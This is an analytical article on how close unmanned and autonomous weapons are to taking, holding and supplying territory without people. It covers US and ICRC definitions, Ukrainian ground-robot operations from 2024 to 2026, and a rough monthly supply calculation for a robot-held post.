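# Autonomous weapons that hold territory and resources without human control: how far they have come and why some people are worried

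## What it means for a weapon to hold ground without human control

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has switched it on. Simple ones have existed for a long time, including land mines and the guns that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles. The large number of weapons and vehicles with nobody aboard is newer. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimates that drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war between Russia and Ukraine. Other unmanned machines there lay mines, carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. People steer nearly all of these machines from a distance.

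Some people worry about a further step, in which forces of machines would seize a piece of land and whatever stands on it, such as a bridge, an oil well or a power station, and keep it with nobody directing them. How close that is depends heavily on what "securing territory and resources" means. The phrase covers several jobs, and machines have done one of them alone for a very long time, while others still take a lot of people.

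### Selecting a target

The US Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines a weapon system as autonomous if, "once activated", it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target means identifying the particular thing, or group of things, to use force on, and engaging it means using that force. The 2012 version had "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the revision dropped "human", but the change seems to matter little because the department still defines an operator as a person.

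The department contrasts this with a semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets that an operator has selected. As long as a person makes that selection, the weapon itself can search for possible targets, track them, rank the ones the operator has picked, time the shot and steer itself over the last stretch (terminal guidance).

That choice can cover a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a particular model. An officer who marks one column on a screen and sends missiles at it is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon. The same missiles could count as autonomous weapons if the officer sent them into a valley to hit any tank of that model. However, Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, pointed out in July 2026 that it is unclear how the department reads the phrase "specific target group", which in theory might cover a formation that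 a drone's own computer vision has identified.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, starts from nearly the same words and explains how such a weapon works in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). A person activates the weapon, and its sensors then measure things like heat, shape, speed or weight. The weapon fires when the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. None of this requires artificial intelligence. The ICRC is worried that the user does not know beforehand who or what will set off the strike, or exactly when and where it will happen.

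The ICRC therefore counts mines as autonomous weapons, along with certain loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find something to hit). The Department of Defense leaves mines outside its directive, even though a mine fits the department's own wording. Both agree that a drone does not qualify if it only navigates by itself or locks on to a target someone has already chosen. No treaty settles the differences. States agreed only in November 2026 to spend two years working on an instrument, without a mandate for a binding one, as Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported. The American wording may also change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. Bondar and Mande at CSIS want the new text to count command software, which assigns targets to many weapons at once,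 as a weapon in its own right.

### Where the person stands

Military writers describe a person's role by its place in a loop, the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. With a person in the loop, the weapon waits until someone approves each attack. With a person on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while someone watches and can stop it. With people out of the loop, nobody can step in before the attack. Paul Scharre, a former US Army infantryman who writes on military technology, sets out this scheme in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, published by War on the Rocks.

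It is tempting to keep the word "autonomous" for weapons with people out of the loop. The Department of Defense does not: its definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. A soldier with a hand on the stop button is supervising an autonomous weapon system. (Whether that soldier has human control, meaning the practical ability to understand, direct, limit and stop the use of force, is something people dispute.)

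The difference between in and on the loop matters in current US military doctrine. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its targeting doctrine, which Bloomberg reporters saw. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carried Bloomberg's report, the revision says that in current practice "a human initiates actions" and envisions systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This doesn't strictly conflict with the doctrine's new chapter, because the official was describing the present and the chapter is about the future.

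"Unmanned" means only that nobody is aboard, and an unmanned weapon can still need several people to operate it. Bondar and Mande at CSIS count three to six people for a strike by one first-person-view drone, a small drone that a pilot flies through a video feed. Besides the pilot, someone watches the sensor feeds, an engineer prepares the payload and a commander decides whether to strike. If jamming or a hill cuts the link to the operator, most of these drones crash or drift off course. Conversely, a ship with a full crew can carry an autonomous gun.

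Scharre's main point in War on the Rocks is that calling a machine autonomous means very little without naming the task. A self-driving car still goes where a passenger sends it. A mine and a toaster both run on simple mechanical switches and need no person once they are set, and they differ in danger only because of what the switch does. For the same reason, he thinks "full autonomy" is a meaningless term, and it does cause confusion. According to one passage in the CSIS paper, nobody has yet fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" (autonomy on board the weapon itself), but according to another, Russia is already fielding "fully autonomous systems" in Ukraine. Both can be true only if "fully autonomous" means something weaker than "true end-to-end edge autonomy".

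### Four tasks in one phrase

Securing territory and resources involves at least four tasks, whether people or machines do them. The first is taking the place, which means getting there and driving out whoever is in it. The second is holding it, which means keeping the opponent out over time and keeping the use of the place for one's own side. The third is supplying the force there with ammunition, fuel or charged batteries, spare parts and repair. The fourth is deciding whom to attack at every stage of the fighting.

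| Task | People on the spot | Remote control | The machine alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a place | Soldiers advance and clear it | Operators drive armed robots in and fire their guns | Robots receive a goal, find a route and fight their way in |
| Holding it | A garrison keeps intruders out and lets its own side through | An operator watches through cameras and fires a gun mounted there | Sensors and guns keep intruders out for weeks and let friendly traffic pass |
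| Supplying the force | Drivers deliver, mechanics repair | An operator steers a cargo robot to the position | Vehicles deliver, reload and repair with nobody dispatching them |
| Deciding whom to attack | A soldier looks and shoots | An operator picks the target on a video feed | The weapon fires when sensor readings match a target profile |

The table describes what each arrangement would look like, not what armies have. A force can also mix the columns. For example, a robot might drive itself to a position but fire only when a distant operator presses a button. In the bottom row, remote control still leaves the decision with a person, but distance changes what that person can see and how reliably an order gets through.

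Only the bottom row bears on whether a weapon is "autonomous" under the American definition or the ICRC's. A self-driving truck that carries shells to the front is not an autonomous weapon system under either definition, and the American directive does not cover unarmed vehicles. This makes sense for a rule about killing, but it is less helpful for judging how long a force could last without people, because a force that selects its own targets will not hold much ground if it runs out of ammunition after a day.

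Holding ground takes more than area denial, which means making a place too dangerous for the opponent to use. The army must also be able to use the place itself. Engineers who mine a bridge deny it to the enemy, but their army holds the bridge only if it can keep the enemy off while its own trucks cross. The difference matters even more for resources, because an oil well is of little use to its owner if no crew can safely approach it.

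Holding ground also takes time, which makes the legal problem much harder. The user of an autonomous weapon cannot judge each strike as it comes. The ICRC concludes that commanders must instead judge all the possible strikes when they activate the weapon, across the whole area and period in which it is active, allowing for any change of circumstances they could reasonably foresee. It adds that they can do this only under strict constraints on the targets and the surroundings. That seems feasible for a few minutes on the open sea. It is hard to see how any commander could do so on the first day for a weapon that will guard a village for a month, while farmers come back to their fields and some enemy soldiers try to surrender.

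### A minefield, a ship's gun and a gun in a trench

A mine explodes when someone steps on it and their weight closes a switch. The only human decision came earlier, perhaps years earlier, when soldiers laid it. Under an international protocol on mines, the ICRC notes, several of the rules that usually govern attacks apply from the time a mine is laid. A minefield therefore automates the decision about whom to attack, though very crudely. It does not capture ground, and it needs almost no supply because a mine lies still and works only once.

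A minefield denies ground to everyone, including the troops who laid it, because they cannot cross it safely either. A pressure switch reacts the same way to a farmer as to a soldier, and once the enemy has cleared a lane, the remaining mines do not move to close it. States eventually agreed to ban anti-personnel mines completely because of these indiscriminate effects. Weapons have therefore long killed people without a human decision at the moment of death, but minefields are poor evidence that machines can hold territory.

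A warship's automatic gun, which navies call a close-in weapon system, is more selective than a mine. It detects an incoming missile and fires without a person approving each shot, since the missile may arrive too fast for that. A member of the crew normally supervises and can cancel or suspend the attack, which puts a person on the loop. The gun chooses its own targets, but only from a narrow class of objects that are always military. The ship goes on using the water around it while the gun keeps missiles away, which is closer to holding territory than anything a minefield can do. The crew do everything else, including bringing the ship there and loading and repairing the gun.

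The Department of Defense has looser rules for this kind of defence. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The department exempts operator-supervised weapons that protect crewed vehicles or staffed installations against sudden or massed attack, provided that they select equipment, not people, as targets. In 2023 it extended the exemption to supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles in the field. A ground robot that uses a gun to shoot down attacking drones while an operator watches could plausibly qualify.

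A remotely fired machine gun is nearly the opposite of a minefield. Soldiers set up the gun in a trench, on a mount or on a ground robot, connect a camera and a radio, and leave. An operator in a shelter behind the line watches the picture and fires. Ukrainian troops have reported that one armed robot guarded a post for 45 days. Although the trench is empty, a person chooses every target, so the gun is unmanned but not autonomous. It automates none of the four tasks. It lets people do two of them, holding the trench and deciding whom to attack, from somewhere safer, but others still have to bring the gun in and keep it loaded and charged. The operator can use it to keep the enemy out and let friendly soldiers through, so it holds ground in a limited sense, but it cannot take a prisoner or dig out a collapsed wall.

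A remotely operated gun guarding a trench depends on its radio link. If jamming cuts the link, the gun can stop firing, which leaves the trench undefended. Engineers can instead give the gun software that takes over and fires at whatever matches a target profile. The gun is then an autonomous weapon with people out of the loop, and it endangers anyone who comes within range, much as a minefield does but over a greater distance. In 2012 the Department of Defense ruled out this fallback for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, requiring that they be designed not to select new targets after losing contact. The 2023 directive does not repeat that requirement. A gun with the fallback, aimed at people, would count as an autonomous weapon system and would have to go through the senior review, so the current policy makes it harder to field but does not forbid it.

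These cases use different combinations of people, remote control and automation for the four tasks, and many other combinations are possible. At the extreme, a force would take ground, hold it, supply itself and select its own targets. A force that lacks one of those abilities might still do great harm, or the gap might make it harmless. Which combinations do armies already have, which are they building, and which would be dangerous?

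## Robots that take and guard positions: the combat record

Armies stationed unmanned guns on borders long before they sent mobile ones into battle. In 2003, South Korea started work on the SGR-A1, a fixed sentry gun for the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas. It combines a machine gun with heat and daylight cameras, a laser rangefinder and voice recognition. Anyone in the zone who fails to give the right password may face an alarm, rubber bullets or live fire. It is still unclear whether a person has to approve the live fire. Researchers at California Polytechnic State University concluded in 2008 that the gun had a fully automatic mode, but a spokesman for its maker, Samsung Techwin, said in 2010 that it could not fire automatically at people it detected. South Korea keeps the details of any deployment secret, so outsiders can't judge how well the gun performs.

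Israel's guns on the Gaza fence have a longer public record. From about 2008 the Israeli army placed remotely fired heavy machine guns in pillboxes a few hundred metres apart. The system could track a person by itself, but a soldier at a distant screen had to fire the gun. The guns covered a strip about 1.5 kilometres deep, and operators shot dozens of people with them. On 7 October 2023 Hamas flew small drones to the fence and dropped explosives on the guns and on the cameras and communications towers that the operators depended on. Its fighters then broke through in many places, and Israel had too few soldiers nearby to stop them. The guns had worked against individuals and small groups for some fifteen years, but they failed against an organised attack by an enemy who knew where they were.

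Nearly everything known about the armed robots fighting in Ukraine comes from the Ukrainian side. Ukrainian units publish films of the robots' successes, manufacturers use the films in advertising, and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy hopes to sell the robots abroad or trade them for weapons. The largest reported failure became public through Russian channels, which have the opposite bias. Human operators steered the robots and fired their weapons in every operation described below, with one doubtful exception.

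### The attack near Lyptsi, December 2024

On 20 December 2024 a spokesman for the Khartiia Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard said on national television that the brigade had attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, without infantry. He said the attack involved "dozens of units of robotic and unmanned equipment", according to the Kyiv Independent's *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones*. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 20, 2024* (2024) gave a stronger version of the claim the same day, in which dozens of ground robots carried machine guns.

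That number is almost certainly too high. Officers who took part later told the newsletter The Counteroffensive that the whole attacking force was around 30 air and ground drones (republished by the Kyiv Independent as *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions*, 2025). Some of the ground robots carried machine guns and others carried explosives to detonate at the target. First-person-view drones, one with an assault rifle, flew above them along with larger copters that dropped munitions, while reconnaissance drones watched the battlefield.

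The brigade's commander had given the units a week to organise the attack. They rehearsed it three times and moved the machines to their starting points 48 hours beforehand. Each drone had its own pilot, and the pilots sat in different places and followed a shared video feed. The assault took an hour or two. The Russians tried to hit the attacking machines with drones but missed. One ground robot got stuck in the mud, and the Ukrainians later recovered it. An officer who advised the units said he had not expected any success.

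The position at Lyptsi was taken mostly by robots, but infantry moved in as soon as they had finished, and Ukrainian troops still held it two months later. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* recounts that the Wall Street Journal watched footage of the fight and heard from a brigade spokesman that the soldiers who went in found Russian corpses. The attack didn't save much manpower. Just under 100 soldiers took part, counting planners and support staff, or about three for every attacking drone, but none of them had to cross open ground under fire.

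### A surrender in Kharkiv region, summer 2025

The next summer, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade attacked a Russian bunker in Kharkiv region that its infantry had already stormed twice, losing men both times. According to the brigade's statement in The Straits Times' *Ukraine launches 100 attacks with robots on front, military unit tells AFP*, this attack used four remotely controlled vehicles, each carrying 30 kilograms of explosives. The first blew up the entrance, and the defenders hid inside. After the second drove up and stopped at the entrance, the Russians wrote on a piece of cardboard that they wanted to surrender.

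Video of the attack supports much of this. Deccan Herald's *Killer robots* describes an aerial drone dropping a bomb to clear the way, one robot exploding while the rest held back, and two soldiers coming out of the trench and walking to the Ukrainian lines. Robots cannot search prisoners or lead them away, but here they did not have to because the Russians went on their own. The operators' threat was also easy to understand because the second robot stood at the door with its explosives still undetonated.

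The brigade calls this the first robotic assault in the world to take prisoners without infantry. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes the surrender of three Russians to a ground robot near Lyman in January 2026 as the first. The accounts may differ because the Ukrainian military held back news of the summer assault for some time. Either way, the novelty was fairly small, because Russian soldiers had been surrendering to flying drones since 2022.

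### The gun at the crossroads

The best evidence that an unmanned gun can guard a position also comes from the summer of 2025. NC13, a unit of the 3rd Assault Brigade, used a Droid TW 12.7, a small tracked robot with a heavy machine gun, in place of an infantry team at a contested crossroads. A spokesperson for the 3rd Army Corps, to which the brigade belongs, said the robot defended the crossroads for 45 days "under constant adversary attack", as quoted in Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026). The operator sat about 10 kilometres away. According to the corps's own post, covered in Ukrinform's *AFU showcase ground robot holding frontline position for 45 days*, no Russians got through and no Ukrainian soldier died.

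The story first came out in November 2025, when the unit's commander gave an interview to DevDroid, which makes the robot. Everyone who vouches for the story therefore either used the robot or sells it. It could still be true, and the accounts agree that no soldiers stood at the crossroads, but they also show that the robot had a lot of help.

The robot needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, Kirichenko (2026) reports in *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. That is about 22 services in 45 days. According to Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks*, it drove forward to the crossroads each day to watch and shoot, and withdrew to a covered location each evening. Presumably drones or neighbouring positions watched the crossroads overnight. During the day, the operator relied on drones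 that circled overhead constantly, found the enemy and passed on the targets, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026), which draws on the original reporting.

The size of the Russian attacks is harder to establish. The gun holds 300 rounds, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun*, and a heavy machine gun can fire that many in under a minute. If mechanics reloaded it only every second day, the operator could fire an average of 150 rounds a day. That may be plenty against two or three men trying to slip past, as Russian infantry often does, but it would not stop a company with armoured vehicles. If the corps is right, the robot and the people who operated and maintained it kept small groups of soldiers out of one crossroads for six weeks. That is a case of an unmanned weapon guarding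 a place, though under remote control and with frequent breaks.

### Zelenskyy's announcement and the attacks of 2026

Zelenskyy brought the subject wide attention on 13 April 2026 in a speech to Ukraine's arms makers. He said that "for the first time in the history of this war" unmanned platforms alone had taken an enemy position, and that the occupiers had surrendered without Ukraine using infantry or losing anyone. The text of the speech, President of Ukraine's *Every New Ukrainian Development Shortens the Distance to Peace* (2026), doesn't say where or when this happened. Some journalists thought he meant Lyptsi. Two days after the speech, the 3rd Assault Brigade said the operation was its own assault from the previous summer, so Zelenskyy was probably describing something that had happened most of a year earlier.

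Experts interviewed for The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026) saw the speech mainly as a public relations move. Ivan Stupak, a military analyst who used to work for Ukraine's security service, guessed that the position was small and secondary but said the next one could be larger. Ukrainian units were already attempting more by then.

In late February 2026, Ukraine's Khartiia Corps used robots to attack a school in the city of Kupiansk. Russian soldiers were using the school as an ammunition store and a base for a drone team, and had hung nets over the windows to keep drones out. Ukrainian drivers operated the robots from a city far from the front, sending them out at night in a snowstorm to hide them from Russian drones. One robot fired rockets at the school to force the Russians away from the windows. Two others drove up to the building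 or into it and exploded, which set off the stored ammunition and brought the school down. The officer who planned the raid told Deccan Herald that at least nine soldiers were inside when it collapsed and that an aerial drone killed one who crawled out. The attack was effective, but it destroyed the building, so there was no position left to hold.

By mid-April NC13 alone claimed more than 100 attacks with ground robots. A source in the company told AFP that a full-scale assault now used five or six exploding robots at once, along with others carrying guns, and that Russian troops had repeatedly mistaken this for an infantry advance and left their positions. That may be the robots' most useful effect in an attack, but it could fade once defenders learn that no soldiers are following.

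Later operations mixed attacking and guarding. In July the 33rd Separate Assault Regiment published footage of robots firing heavy machine guns at Russian soldiers, who radioed that they were under machine-gun fire but did not realise what was shooting. All the robots then drove back to base, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Roboți ucraineni trag cu mitraliere grele asupra militarilor ruși*. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) opens with a similar fight, perhaps the same one, in which operators used two machine-gun robots and three aerial drones to kill five Russians who had slipped behind the lines north of Dobropillya. Also in July, the Ukrainians dropped an armed robot from the air onto the Kinburn Spit, a strip of Russian-occupied coast south of Mykolaiv, with no clear result.

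Robots probably contributed most to taking territory in Operation Vivaldi, an offensive by the 3rd Army Corps in the Lyman sector. The corps says it recaptured 277 square kilometres by the time the operation ended in October 2026. Its operators shelled Russian positions with grenade launchers mounted on robots, then blew the robots up inside the fortifications. Heavy drones carried other robots over the front and set them down behind Russian lines. In *Роботи замість піхоти* ("Robots instead of infantry"), a Ukrainian translation of his work for Euromaidan Press, the military writer David Axe (2026) describes aerial drones and ground robots as the operation's main striking force. They also cleared mines, and the corps turned old armoured personnel carriers into remotely driven bombs. All of these jobs help an army to take ground rather than hold it.

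The doubtful exception to remote control is the robots that drones set down behind Russian lines. According to the Ukrainian channel 24 Канал's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* ("The first assault in history using only robots"), these robots then start moving autonomously towards their assigned targets. Even if this is accurate, the robots only drive themselves to targets that people picked, which would not make them autonomous weapon systems.

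### The assault by 28 robots

In early November 2026, Russian channels published footage of what would be one of the largest robot assaults described so far. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault* (2026) reported the Russian account on 6 November. In that account, eighteen of the vehicles carried two single-shot grenade launchers each, two carried automatic grenade launchers and eight carried explosives. Russian reconnaissance spotted them as they approached, and drone pilots stopped them with first-person-view drones and dropped munitions. Pro-Russian sources say all 28 were destroyed.

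Much of this is uncertain. One Ukrainian website dates the clash to 28 October, while Axe puts it on or shortly before 30 October, near the village of Druzheliubivka. He calls it the largest confirmed attack of its kind, but Ukraine's command had not confirmed it by 6 November, and Defence24 treats the number of robots and the outcome as unresolved. The footage shows drones striking robots on their way to the Russian lines, but not whether any robot got close enough to attack. Ukraine's silence is consistent with a failure, since its units readily publicise successes.

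If the Russian account is roughly right, sending more robots did not make up for losing surprise. The defenders at Lyptsi had never seen a coordinated attack by ground robots. Two years later, the Russians saw 28 slow vehicles coming in daylight and had plenty of cheap drones to send at them. Axe argues in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that the defeat will not matter much, because Ukraine builds these machines by the tens of thousands and the next 28 might get through. He has a point, since no attacking soldiers die when an attack without infantry fails. But Russia can also easily replace its small aerial drones, and it has to replace only the ones it uses.

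### Russian ground robots

Russia also uses ground robots, apparently more for supply than for assault. The Lowy Institute notes that Russian forces recorded a sharp increase in the use of these robots along the whole front in the winter of 2025. The forces are also developing vehicles that carry and launch small attack drones, and Russian developers plan to build a combat platform called Cultivator and a robot swarm called Roy. It is much less clear how well Russia's systems work in battle than how well Ukraine's do, partly because English-language reporting relies heavily on Ukrainian sources.

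Ukraine's figures for Russian losses suggest that Russia uses ground robots widely, but the figures are inconsistent. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) also gives a separate tally from Ukraine's General Staff, which was 3,213 for the whole period since 2022. A hit need not destroy a robot, and the two offices may count differently, but neither number is reliable enough to treat as exact. Ukraine also says that these losses force Russia to send soldiers and armoured vehicles on supply runs again. If so, Russia had come to depend on the robots for supply.

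Russia has been at a further disadvantage since February 2026, when Starlink blocked Russian military use of its terminals. Many Ukrainian operators use Starlink's satellite internet to connect to their robots.

### What the monthly mission counts measure

Ukraine's defence ministry publishes a monthly count of missions by ground robots. The count rose from just over 2,900 in November 2025 to more than 9,000 in March 2026, 25,143 in August and 31,398 in October, nearly eleven times the November 2025 figure.

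People disagree about what these missions involved. Deccan Herald said the 9,000 missions in March were carried out by vehicles "equipped with explosives, machine guns or other weapons". If so, robots carried out about 300 armed missions a day, which would change any estimate of how close they are to replacing infantry.

It is almost certainly a mistake. The announcement itself, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March* (2026), refers to "combat and logistical missions", which may have started the confusion. The tasks it lists are ammunition delivery, logistical support and casualty evacuation. The ministry's October figure covers logistics and evacuation, according to Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026), whose title translates as "Ground robots carry out over 30,000 logistics and evacuation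 missions in a month for the first time". Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) reports that the vast majority are simple supply runs.

The counting method also suggests that the monthly totals don't include many armed missions. The numbers come from DELTA, the Ukrainian military's battlefield software, which gained a function for planning and reporting robot missions in December 2025 (ArmyInform, *DELTA expands*, 2026). A unit enters a supply or evacuation mission, someone verifies the result, and the unit earns points that it can spend on equipment. By 19 October 2026 the ministry had counted nearly 168,000 of these missions, which it called logistical. The monthly totals add up to roughly the same number.

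Assaults are rare by comparison. In September, UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* put their number in the dozens. NC13 claims more than 100 attacks by April, and other units also attack with robots. Even if NC13 had carried out 100 attacks in the first three months of 2026 alone, they would have equalled about 0.4 percent of the missions counted in that time.

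The growth also needs careful interpretation. For a few of the months, the ministry has released the number of units using robots, which allows a rough calculation.

| Month | Missions | Units using robots | Missions per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | about 2,900 | 67 | 43 |
| January 2026 | 7,511 | 117 | 64 |
| March 2026 | 9,072 | 167 | 54 |
| May 2026 | 14,059 | 230 | 61 |

The numbers of units for January and May come from *UGVs have carried out more than 50,000 evacuation and delivery missions* (2026). Total missions nearly doubled between those months because about twice as many units were counted, not because the average unit sent out more missions. Many of the added units surely got their first robots in that period, but some may have already had robots and started reporting to earn points. In two weeks of December, 82 units joined the scheme. The rise since May is too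 large for late reporting to explain much of it, and by then ground robots were a normal part of almost every Ukrainian brigade.

DELTA logs only successful missions, so the monthly totals do not show how often robots get through. One Ukrainian officer, cited by the Lowy Institute, said that in some conditions robots fail to arrive four times out of five, though that is very unlikely to be the average.

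The counts are good evidence that remotely controlled machines have taken over a large share of the most dangerous deliveries. They are weak evidence about holding ground, because the water and ammunition that robots bring to a trench are for soldiers who are still in it.

### Why robots struggle to hold ground

Most ground robots run on wheels or tracks, which are simple, cheap and easy to mend but cannot follow a soldier over a wall or through a flooded ditch. The first objection to robots as infantry in RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) is that people can climb, jump and wade unassisted in ways that machines still cannot match. Demonstration videos of robots crossing rubble do not show that they can cross broken ground under fire. Four-legged robots might do better in theory. The Ukrainian army considers humanoid robots too heavy and expensive, and they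 often topple over.

Ukrainians could also adapt their trenches for robots. Tonya Levchuk, who runs a foundation that supports Ukraine, told the Lowy Institute that trenches will have to become wider and smoother, with better cover from above, so that robots can move through them. This might help a garrison defending its own trenches, but it doesn't help an attacker, who has to enter trenches that the enemy dug.

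Letting the robot drive itself would free the operator but make the terrain problem harder, because software would have to judge every rut and crater. RAND wrote in April 2026 that the robots' autonomy mostly covered specific jobs, such as highlighting enemy positions for the operator, and did not extend to driving. In late November of that year, a Ukrainian regiment claimed that a ground robot had driven nearly 20 kilometres on a combat mission without an operator's intervention. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026) reports that soldiers had first scanned the route with a laser to build a three-dimensional model. Scanning suits a supply road that the army uses every day, but it is much less useful for an assault, because nobody can scan the enemy's side of the field in advance and shelling can change the ground overnight.

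RAND and Kirichenko find ground robots harder to spot than trucks and other crewed vehicles, while Deccan Herald finds them slower and more visible than small aerial drones, and therefore more vulnerable. Being harder to spot than a truck is an advantage in deliveries, where the robot replaces one. When guarding a position, however, the robot replaces a soldier who can lie still under a roof of logs, and any robot that drives up, fires a heavy machine gun and drives off again reveals its position.

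Most of these robots survive at the front for only about 24 hours before the battery dies or the enemy finds and destroys them. The gun at the crossroads lasted 45 days largely because it kept withdrawing, which requires a safe place to go and a passable track. It is therefore a poor guide to how a robot would do in a captured trench on the far side of no man's land. Operators can also lose the radio or satellite link, and the robot cannot guard its position without it.

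The main limit is that in the rare operations where unmanned systems clear a trench, soldiers must then go in to hold it, or at least to change the batteries. At Lyptsi, infantry went in within minutes. Besides shooting at people who approach, holding ground involves tasks such as searching cellars, repairing the trench and working out whether a man in the ruins is a soldier or a resident. Kirichenko writes that when small groups of Russians get into a town, it takes soldiers to clear them out and hold the place. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, says robots already let the army pull people back from the front line and reduce casualties, but he thinks the technology cannot yet replace humans at scale.

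Ukraine's war at sea shows how much unmanned weapons can achieve without holding territory. Its naval drones, small remotely controlled boats that carry explosives or missiles, have helped to sink or damage more than a dozen Russian warships and have shot down helicopters. An underwater drone also struck a submarine. Kirichenko credits these attacks with forcing Russia to withdraw the rest of its Black Sea Fleet from occupied Crimea to Russia itself. This is large-scale area denial by a country with hardly any navy. Ukraine has also regained the use of waters off its western coast, where cargo ships again sail to Odesa. But Russia still occupies Crimea, including the naval base that drones made too dangerous for its fleet.

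The 3rd Army Corps wants to go further on land than anyone else has. Its commander, Andrii Biletskyi, told Reuters, in a report carried by Mint, that it aims to replace around a third of its frontline troops with unmanned systems by the end of 2026. He called the replacement of infantry by ground robots the next "revolution" in warfare and said infantry now performs only about 10 percent of the tasks it had before drones dominated the battlefield. Elsewhere he has said that units that embrace the robots could cut their frontline infantry by up to 30 percent by the end of the year, and by up to 80 percent some day.

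The nearer figure, a third of the frontline troops, is conceivable for a corps whose robots already do most of the carrying. The 3rd Assault Brigade moves about 70 percent of its frontline supplies by ground robot, according to one of its officers, so fewer soldiers have to carry them to the trenches on foot. But that is much less than a third of the whole corps, and RAND points out that remotely operated robots do not drastically reduce the number of people an army needs. Many of the soldiers who leave the trenches will be needed a few kilometres back to drive, load and fix the robots.

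## Supply, repair and production: how long machines can last without people

A robot guarding a trench needs no food or sleep, but its battery drains even when nothing happens, and it can fire only the ammunition that someone has loaded. Those supplies come from a depot. The depot relies on workshops and factories, which need chips, motors, batteries and the minerals that go into them. Any force can hold ground only as long as this supply chain keeps running, and people still work at every stage of it, even where robots make the deliveries.

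### Power and ammunition

Driving takes the most power, but a robot also uses power while standing guard. If its camera, radio, computer and winter battery heater together draw 200 watts, it uses 4.8 kilowatt-hours a day. The 200 watts is a guess, and the true figure would vary a lot between models. Lithium batteries store very roughly 150 watt-hours per kilogram, so the robot would need about 32 kilograms of freshly charged batteries every day, even if it never moved or fired.

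Solar panels could supply some of the power. A square metre of panel yields around one kilowatt-hour on a clear summer day in Ukraine, so about five square metres would be enough in July. The yield in December is a small fraction of that, and drones can easily spot a large panel. Diesel holds a lot of energy per kilogram, but a generator gives off heat and noise, and somebody has to refuel it.

Ammunition is heavy too. The robot that guarded a crossroads for 45 days carried 300 rounds for its heavy machine gun, which weigh nearly 50 kilograms with their links and boxes. Some tanks and warships have guns that load automatically from a magazine, but the crew fill the magazine. On a small ground robot, a soldier typically opens the gun and lays in a new belt by hand. Better target recognition or navigation would not let the robot reload itself, because reloading takes something like hands.

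### What one post would need in a month

A rough calculation shows which of these needs matters most. It is for a post with one armed robot and no soldiers, supplied by a Ukrainian cargo robot called the Bizon-L. The Bizon-L carries 300 kilograms and has a range of 50 kilometres, according to Military Times' *Ukraine to field 25,000 ground robots in push to replace soldiers* (2026). Most of the other inputs are assumptions.

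| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Load of one cargo robot | 300 kg | Stated payload of the Bizon-L |
| Distance from depot to post | 10 km | Assumption; the round trip is well within the stated range |
| Charged batteries | 50 kg a day | Assumption: 200 watts on standby, plus short drives |
| Ammunition | 50 kg a day | Assumption: one full load of 300 rounds |
| Spare parts, nets and other stores | 50 kg a day | Assumption |
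| Chance of losing a cargo robot, each way | 5, 20 or 80% | Assumptions; 80% treats one officer's worst case for failed deliveries as losses |
| Life of the armed robot at the post | 45, 10 or 1 days | 45 from the crossroads; 10 is an assumption; 1 is the usual survival time at the front |

The post uses 150 kilograms a day, which comes to 4,500 kilograms, or 15 full loads, in a 30-day month. If the chance of losing a robot on each leg is *q*, the depot has to send out 15/(1 − *q*) cargo robots for 15 to arrive. Losses on the way there and back add up to 15 × (*q*/(1 − *q*) + *q*) cargo robots a month. An armed robot that lasts *L* days needs replacing 30/*L* times a month. Its replacements run the same risk on the way, so the depot has to send out 30/(*L* × (1 − *q*)) a month.

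| Per month | Quiet (5%, 45 days) | Contested (20%, 10 days) | Very dangerous (80%, 1 day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply runs started | 16 | 19 | 75 |
| Cargo robots lost | 1 or 2 | 7 | 72 |
| Armed robots sent as replacements | fewer than 1 | 4 | 150 |
| Replacement robots in total | about 2 | about 11 | about 220 |

The number of robots the enemy destroys matters most here. Payload and range hardly matter because one delivery every two days is enough, which is also how often mechanics serviced the gun at the crossroads. From the second case to the third, supply runs increase fourfold, but cargo robot losses increase tenfold.

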